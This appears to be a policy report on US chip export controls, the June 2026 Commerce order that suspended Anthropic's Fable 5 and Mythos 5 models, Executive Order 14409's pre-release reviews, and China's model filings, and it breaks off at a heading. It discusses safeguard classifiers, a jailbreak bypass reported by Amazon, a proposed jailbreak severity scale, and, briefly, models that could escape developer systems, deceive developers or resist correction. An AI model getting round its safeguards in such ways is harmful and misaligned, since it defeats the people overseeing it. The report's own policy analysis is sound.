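Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers continued to supply it. Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker under US sanctions, may have been one of them. The controls do not prohibit sales to Chinese companies inside the United States, so Aivres could buy chips without a licence. Huang told the senators that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips to China, and investigators have not yet established what Nvidia knew.

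If a chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, then $2 billion would buy about 50,000 chips, the number the AI Diffusion Rule's ordinary cap allowed a whole country over three years. Some of Megaspeed's chips may not have gone to China, since a customer such as Alibaba could have used them remotely.

Senators treated remote use of American chips as a separate danger. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to speed up their work on models. The new rule includes claims about whether such rentals were legal before November 2026, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

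Chinese developers' total compute is equally uncertain, because it includes legally bought, smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips. The Megaspeed case suggests that they have less than they want, since buyers who could get enough chips openly would have little reason to go to such trouble to get them through Singapore. But it also suggests that a well-financed buyer could get a great many chips despite the rules.

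Enforcement has been weak partly for lack of money. Ball reported in 2025 that BIS was underfunded and relied on outdated computer systems, even though both parties supported the controls. Companies that profit from the sales therefore do much of the checking. McGuire sees the affair as a warning against leaving enforcement to them, and wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to trace chips to individual data centres.

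### Does a narrow control stay narrow?

The Biden administration promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few products for one rival. In just over two years, a restriction on Chinese purchases had become a worldwide licensing system. Ball argues that this expansion after 2022 followed from the initial restriction. When a government restricts a physical product that people badly want, some will obtain it through third countries, shell companies or rented servers. Officials must then either accept these workarounds or regulate them too.

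The official record partly supports this argument. In January 2025 BIS called its worldwide controls on large clusters "a logical extension" of its earlier ones. In November 2026, while repealing much of that system, it used the same phrase for its rule on remote access. BIS also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or new chip controls. But the January 2026 rule made it easier for China to get H200s, and a licence requirement for five more countries is much narrower than one for the whole world. Each loophole creates pressure to expand the controls, but governments can resist it, especially when allies and chipmakers object.

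Ball also fears that the controls will backfire. They seem to have led China to invest even more in its own chip industry, and once that industry can make leading-edge chips, the United States will lose its leverage. Ball considers this inevitable, though he gives no date. Supporters of the controls want to delay it by restricting the machines that make chips. The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of a widely used type of lithography machine, and McGuire expects Congress to pass it by the end of 2026. He also expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the restrictions on Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months, making it harder for a president to trade those restrictions away.

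Ball concedes that the controls have "worked reasonably well" and seem to have held back China's AI industry. DeepSeek built strong models anyway, but he reports that leading supporters of the controls say they never expected to stop China from training a frontier model. They wanted to deny China the economy-wide benefits of AI, which depend on having enough chips to run models for millions of users. Ball finds this sensible, but points out that it undermines another common justification, that frontier models are weapons, because if they are, a rival that can train even one already has the weapon.

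Supporters therefore have a stronger case that the controls help in long-term competition between states than that they prevent a single catastrophe. A country short of chips can run fewer experiments, serve fewer customers and give its armed forces fewer AI agents, and even a one-year lead in all three could be very valuable. But a shortage would do little to stop someone who needs only four chips and a downloaded model to plan an attack.

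## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

Chip controls mostly affect models that nobody has trained yet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the same export law against two models already in use, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, their developer, Anthropic, switched them off for every customer worldwide. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), this was the first time the United States had used export controls to pull a commercial AI product, as opposed to hardware, off the market.

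### From launch to shutdown

Fortune (2026) reported that in April Anthropic shared a first Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that its skill at finding software flaws made wider release too risky. On 9 June Anthropic launched two products built on one newer model. According to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme, while Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever used.

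The most important of these were classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like dangerous hacking. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a trick that got slightly past them would probably still not reach anything dangerous.

Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic test the safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a bypass that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic said at the launch that narrower bypasses were probably unavoidable.

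Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then reported a bypass. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took it to senior officials. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic, however, says it received only verbal evidence of a minor problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce set a 90-minute deadline before it imposed the controls.

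Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

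### How the order worked

The order's authority came from the Export Control Reform Act, which is also the basis of the chip rules. The Act covers civilian goods, software and technology that could also serve military purposes. BIS's regulations under the Act normally specify in advance which items need a licence and for which countries.

An "is informed" letter is faster than writing a new rule or adding the product to a public list. BIS privately informs one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction, and the requirement binds the company immediately. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

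Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter, one of which is a regulation on items that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. A model that is very good at hacking plausibly raises that risk. But the regulation names particular countries, and Lutnick's order applied to foreigners of every nationality, including Canadians. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds so broadly.

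The other ground is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In a letter of 18 June, four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in that section (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not require it (S&P Global, 2026). His answer does not address whether the section on emerging technology required interagency review or public notice.

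The deemed-export rule extended the order to people inside the country. It treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The rule defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. For example, showing a controlled design to an Indian engineer in San Francisco counts as an export to India if she is on a temporary visa, but not if she has a green card.

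An employer can follow such a rule because it knows who its employees are, but Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users and no reliable way to check their nationality in real time. It could have blocked connections from abroad, but that would not have identified a foreign engineer in San Francisco. Because the order took effect immediately and carried criminal penalties, Anthropic blocked all users.

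Lutnick may have intended this result. According to a Wall Street Journal reporter's post copied on Backlist, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Lutnick, "This means we can't have the model out", and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the exchange happened, Commerce used export law to carry out a product recall. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic (Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

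The shutdown also hampered people trying to make the models safer. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models, and the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

### How access returned

On 14 June, more than 120 cybersecurity and technology professionals asked the government to lift the order and adopt a new process for assessing AI risk, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce the next day, and daily talks followed.

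Lutnick partly relented on 26 June with a second letter that exempted Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" on an attached list, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the exemption allowed more than 100 American companies, government agencies and other institutions to use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

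On 30 June a third letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | No customers | No customers |
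| 26–30 June | No customers | Listed US organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From 1 July | The public, worldwide | The approved US organisations, with talks under way about other partners |

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. This makes sense under an access-oriented approach, because officials knew who would be using Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The government still had influence after its legal control ended. On the day Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials over which other American and foreign partners would get Mythos 5.

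The main technical change was a new classifier for Fable 5, trained to recognise the behaviour Amazon had reported. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

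Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before broad release. It said it would report significant jailbreaks quickly and dedicate staff and computing power to joint research. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them.

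Whether the original problem justified any of this is still disputed. According to Sacks, the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and says all of them could match the most serious result in Amazon's report. If so, the order denied foreign attackers very little, since they could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but its claim is specific enough for others to check, while Lutnick's letter gave no technical evidence. CAISI's reported view of the original safeguards also supports the company, although that account comes from Anthropic.

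The lack of a common industry scale for the severity of a jailbreak is part of the difficulty. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same, while a bypass that gave strangers most of Mythos 5's hacking skill would score high. With such a scale, Commerce and Anthropic could at least have argued about the same measurements on 12 June.

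### Is using a hosted model an export?

The order treated a foreign person's use of a model on an American server as an export. BIS had long taken a different view of cloud services. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated remote use of software as outside export control if the customer received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that authority.

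Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also finds the government's position weak. A Fable 5 user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. The June order went further than the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, whose category 4E091 covered only weights, not API use.

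One possible answer is distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of practising on its models. If a rival can train its own model on the replies, access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology. The Harvard essay compares this to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct some of the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a release. Distillation also has little to do with the bypass that led to the order, and the concern would apply equally to Anthropic's other models, which Commerce did not restrict.

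Another argument, which Rozenshtein sets out, is that the models' replies could themselves be controlled technology. The regulations define technology broadly enough to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks, so a reply explaining how to build such a tool might count, and the user plainly receives it. This argument seems stronger, but it would justify controlling particular replies, not all use of a model by every foreigner. It would support a complete ban only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous replies, so the legal question again depends on the technical dispute. Lutnick also did not specify in his letter which controlled items the models could help to produce.

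The order had a stronger legal basis when applied to Anthropic's own employees. Of everything involved, model weights best fit the legal definition of technology, so giving a foreign engineer in California direct access to them is probably a deemed export. But the company might have needed some of its foreign engineers to repair the safeguards, and Lutnick's 26 June exemption covered them.

There is still a good policy reason to treat remote use like an export. Reddie observes that with hosted models, the capability crosses the border while the technology stays in the country. A foreign hacker may not care whether a model runs on her computer or in Virginia. That is a sound argument for Congress to extend the law, but it does not show that the existing law already applied.

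On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington. The case, to which Anthropic was not a party, could have settled the matter. Legion's platform relied on Anthropic's models, and its development team included Canadians working in Canada. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* describes one of Legion's main arguments, that no existing export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model.

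Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane, in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether hosted use is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said that until policymakers set clear rules, every company building on American AI faces "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". Future plaintiffs may also have trouble getting a ruling, because Commerce can end a case by withdrawing the order.

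### Speed or a fair process

The government's case for the order is mainly that it had to act quickly. Once a way around a public model's safeguards is known, people can use it the same day, while an ordinary regulation takes months to write. Congress had passed no law for suspending a frontier model, and an "is informed" letter was available immediately. According to Sacks, officials used the letter reluctantly, after Anthropic had put keeping its product on sale ahead of safety. Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon. Commerce spokesman Benno Kass cited the two weeks it took to reach the partial exemption as evidence of the department's diligence.

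In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei had argued in an essay for a similar process with outside risk assessment and protection against political favouritism. But Anthropic objected that Lutnick had disclosed no evidence or standard. It said that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same test would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

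Critics also faulted Anthropic. The security writer Tom Uren wrote in Lawfare that the company should simply have agreed when officials asked it to reassess its safeguards, and that a developer that keeps announcing how dangerous its models are should expect governments to take notice. Both points are fair, but they concern how Anthropic handled the request, and other developers would still not know what could get their models suspended.

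The need for speed is a good defence of how Commerce acted on the first evening, but a weaker one for the next 18 days, when it could have published its reasons and a test for restoring access without delaying anything. Its silence also encouraged suspicion about the government's motives. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the two were still in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills. None of this proves that officials were punishing Anthropic, but a published standard would have made the accusation much easier to answer.

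The four House members asked whether Commerce had judged all models against the same standard and what would persuade it to restore access. In a letter of 3 August (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), five Democratic senators asked how the administration would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, and how a company could submit evidence or appeal. They also warned that customers who cannot rely on American models may switch to Chinese ones, and noted as evidence that shares in one Chinese AI laboratory roughly doubled after the shutdown. The rise reflects investors' expectations and does not show that customers switched, though a business that had lost its main AI model overnight would have reason to want a second supplier.

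Jay Obernolte, one of the four House members, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks after their letter. Its emergency procedure would normally have given Anthropic notice, the right to a hearing and written conditions for lifting the order. A bypass that gave attackers nothing beyond what older models already offered would probably not have met the bill's test of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the bill would not have brought Anthropic before a judge much sooner, because a provisional order can last 45 days and the suspension lasted 18.

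At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to take part in the voluntary pre-release reviews that President Trump had ordered on 2 June. Kessler warned that BIS still has "tools at our disposal" for restricting the models of developers that do not take part.

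## Executive Order 14409 and release through trusted partners

The voluntary reviews that Bera asked about come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. The order invites developers to show their most capable hacking models to the government first, then to a group of "trusted partners", and only later to everyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI had already started releasing some models in a similar way on their own initiative.

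### The companies' own lists

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which offered its first Mythos model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations. The model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and these organisations could repair them. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Microsoft, Apple, Google, the Linux Foundation, JPMorganChase and several security companies among the partners. Many of them write or protect software that much of the world uses, so their repairs also protect people who never use the model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the independent developer Willison (2026) thought restricting access to the model sounded necessary.

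By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, the company announced that it was extending the programme to about 150 more organisations, each of which would have to meet its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the US government among those the company had worked with beforehand.

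OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, relies more on applications for access. It addresses the problem that attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A defender may need working attack code to prove that a flaw is real, and a criminal needs the same code to break in, so a model that refuses every such request is of little use to defenders. In April OpenAI therefore began to focus less on restricting what its models would do and more on verifying who was asking, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes. It released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version that lets vetted users do more security work.

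The first organisations OpenAI announced ranged from open-source security teams and vulnerability researchers to large enterprises, according to its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). Applicants supply extra identification and explain their professional need. OpenAI acknowledges on its current application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that these checks will not prevent all misuse. It still prohibits approved users from stealing data, creating malware or testing other people's systems without permission. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

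Both programmes limit access on security grounds, but the companies designed them and chose the users. Under the executive order, the government would help choose the users.

### The order step by step

Government testing before release had begun before June. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreements with the Commerce Department's standards agency, and in May the department announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that some officials wanted a system that would give the government first access to new models but no power to block them. Disagreement over how strict and compulsory the system should be then delayed the order for weeks.

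The final text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), begins by giving the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. The NSA collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, while CISA protects civilian networks. The order does not define advanced cyber capabilities, and developers see the assessments only "as appropriate".

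The NSA's director then decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for a decision while still building the model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadline for an answer and that a developer would have little chance of contesting a decision based on classified evidence.

If a model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. Earlier drafts reportedly set the period at 90 days. The order requires suitable protection for the developer's secrets and intellectual property. Officials may also want the model for their own work. Three days after the order, Trump told national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

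The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government select together, although many accounts describe the period as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does. For example, if a developer gave the government a model on 1 September and officials used the full period, the partners could receive it on 1 October, but the order sets no date for public release.

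Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export control. Wilson Sonsini considers a covered frontier model a strong candidate for export controls, so a developer that volunteers for the test could help officials build a case for restricting its model.

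### How GPT-5.6 reached the public

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first major model to go through something like this sequence, although officials were still designing the process. The company began showing the model to the government about a month before launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met White House officials in early June. On 24 June, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

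The White House's cyber and science offices then asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI's own results make that comparison plausible. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the strongest of three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, while producing about a third as much output. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "critical" level in its safety framework.

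OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each one. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Altman told staff in a memo quoted by The Information that officials would be "approving access customer by customer".

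CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, continued to examine the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had told the company it could go ahead. OpenAI released all three versions to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

| Step in the order | What happened with GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Classified benchmark sets a threshold | Benchmark not due until August; CAISI tested the model |
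| NSA director designates the model | No threshold yet; officials reportedly compared it with Mythos |
| Government access for up to 30 days before partners | About a month of previews |
| Developer and government choose partners | About 20 companies, approved by the government |
| Wider release, with no licence required | Public release 13 days later, after more testing and meetings |

The process took about six weeks from the first previews to public release. OpenAI accepted the limited launch as the quickest route to a general release, but said this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default". It wanted a repeatable procedure for later models.

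### The framework that officials withheld

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials went through the framework with invited companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but said they did not plan to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

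Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the meetings. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), a covered model must be closed (the developer keeps the weights private), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. "National-security risks" could include much more than hacking, so the framework may be broader than the order that created it.

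During the government's 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who used them. Various officials would take part, rather than a single agency. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. Testing a near-final version makes the results more relevant to the public, because late changes to training or safeguards can alter what a model does. But it also means that officials may first see a dangerous model after the developer's own staff have used it for months.

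The framework excludes open-weight models and states that it does not restrict them once released. That makes sense for weights already on the internet, but less sense before publication, when a review could still prevent a permanent mistake. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies at the August meeting they were considering whether to include such models.

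Many developers with less advanced systems will probably be outside the framework too. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies that missed the briefings may not volunteer because they don't know the terms. It is also unclear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when policy analyst Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders could not determine.

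By then Trump had given AI policy to a larger group. On 4 October, a week after meeting the heads of the biggest AI companies, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks among its members. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for, which makes the deadline 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

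According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. The force's subject is much broader than the June order's, so its report could lead to changes in the framework or to a different system.

### Is this licensing?

The government maintains that the reviews are voluntary. After reports that it had cleared GPT-5.6, a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) printed the statement alongside its source's account of the clearance. The statement correctly describes the order, since OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaching it.

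Critics from different political camps think the legal position matters less than the pressure on developers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner wrote for the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the government now decides which standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. Commerce's treatment of Anthropic, he says, is an implicit threat to every other developer. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime". *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch.

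The timing partly supports their argument. The request to OpenAI came less than two weeks after Anthropic had to withdraw its models, and Kessler's warning at the July hearing made the threat more explicit. But fear of an export order cannot explain everything OpenAI did. The company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown and already expected that it might have to stagger the launch. It had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the number to about 20. The pressure seems to have made the restrictions tighter than OpenAI had planned, though it may not have been the reason for them.

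Companies can also have their own reasons to take part. Just Security suggests asking how voluntary rules increase the power of both the industry and the White House. A developer that helps choose trusted partners can favour useful customers, and it can advertise that its model passed a government review. Google said in July that it had given officials early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Staying out becomes harder as more developers join, and the law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary schemes with wide participation often become the expected standard.

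A developer with a closed model as capable as Mythos would therefore find it hard to refuse. "De facto licensing" is a fair description for the few companies in that position, but not for smaller companies or developers of open-weight models, which the framework mostly does not address.

Even for the leading companies, a successful review under the order does not provide the security of a licence, which its holder can normally point to if officials change their minds. The US government helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, but Commerce still restricted the model three days afterwards. The order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

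*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join. The review therefore provides less protection the freer developers are to refuse. The government could try to close the gap with the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Biden administration used the act to demand information about models. Congress could also make the reviews compulsory. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order has already created the government benchmark that a workable mandatory system would need to show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

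### What a hacking test misses

This kind of benchmark measures an ability directly, so it avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds. Hacking is also one of the easier abilities to test, since a model either breaks into a test system or does not. But developers cannot know before training how well the finished model will hack, especially when the scoring is secret.

The larger problem is that the order does not ask officials to measure a model's biological capabilities. A model that could give expert help with a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order's definition, although the EU's Code and California's law both treat biological weapons as a main concern. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, it reported broad improvements in biology as well as in hacking, and described classifiers that check the model's answers for biological misuse. However, the reported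 reason for the government's request was the model's resemblance to Mythos. The framework's vaguer reference to national-security risks might cover biology, but a developer outside the briefings cannot tell whether it does.

The benchmark only partly covers loss of control. It measures hacking ability, which would make it easier for a model to escape from its developer's systems, but it would not necessarily reveal whether a model tends to deceive its developer or resist correction. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, which includes making models act on human values, to AI security, which protects models from outside threats such as cyberattacks.

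Testing one model at a time also has limits. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that important capabilities increasingly come from several models working together, sharing memory and using outside tools. GPT-5.6 already had an "ultra" mode that split a task among several agents. A model that falls below the threshold on its own might exceed it with more agents, better tools or further training. De Mooy would therefore pair any threshold with checks for material changes after training and extend the review to whole systems of agents.

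### What defenders can do with a head start

Early access is valuable only if defenders can use it to make software safer before attackers get similar help. A partner first runs the model on its own code and gets a list of suspected flaws. Engineers must then confirm each flaw, tell the software's maintainers, and write and test a patch, which users then have to install. According to Anthropic, Mythos made the search so fast that the later steps became the bottleneck.

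The 10,000 flaws found by late May average about 200 per partner. If a partner's engineers could confirm and repair five a day, they would need 40 working days, or eight weeks. Mythos Preview's first partners had about nine weeks before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The companies in OpenAI's preview had 13 days, which is enough to find many flaws but probably not to fix most of them.

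The order tries to help with the later steps through a Treasury-led clearinghouse. AI companies and infrastructure operators could use it to avoid scanning for the same flaws twice, check what they find and decide which patches to send out first. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. It also warns that a federal store of sensitive details about models and cyber threats would attract attackers.

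A short list of partners leaves most defenders without the tool. OpenAI made this argument against its own restricted launch, and said Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. If that is right, the 13-day delay may have hurt defenders more than attackers. OpenAI had a commercial interest in making this argument, and it admitted that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

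Sharing results can spread some of the benefit without sharing the model. Anthropic's first agreements with its Glasswing partners required confidentiality, but the company later let them publish their findings, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. A small hospital, for example, would benefit when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, but it would still be exposed to any flaws in an old patient-record system that no partner has examined.

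The order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations often have few security staff, so they may need help fixing flaws more than finding new ones. Each new user also gives criminals another account to steal. In competitive industries, Ropes & Gray expects the choice of partners to matter commercially, because a bank chosen as a partner could get the most capable models before its rivals.

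## China's model filings and its emerging limits on foreign access

China already requires something like the government preview that is voluntary in the United States. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to test it, submit the results and wait for officials to accept them. In 2026 China also began to limit what its AI companies may sell or transfer abroad.

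### From news feeds to chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, shares its staff and offices with a Communist Party body. It worked with other ministries to build the domestic system through three sets of rules. The first set, from December 2021, covered the algorithms that choose what people see in news feeds, online shops and video apps. It required operators of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to file details of their algorithms. The second, from November 2022, covered synthetic images, sound, video and text, and added requirements to label artificial content and check users' identities.

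The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, extended these ideas to chatbots. Providers must respect privacy and intellectual property, avoid discrimination and uphold "core socialist values". They may not produce pornography, promote terrorism or incite people to overthrow the state. Any service that could influence public opinion, which in practice includes most public chatbots, needs a security assessment and a filing.

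The Measures exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore use a model internally for months, or sell it only to foreigners, without filing anything.

### What a chatbot must pass

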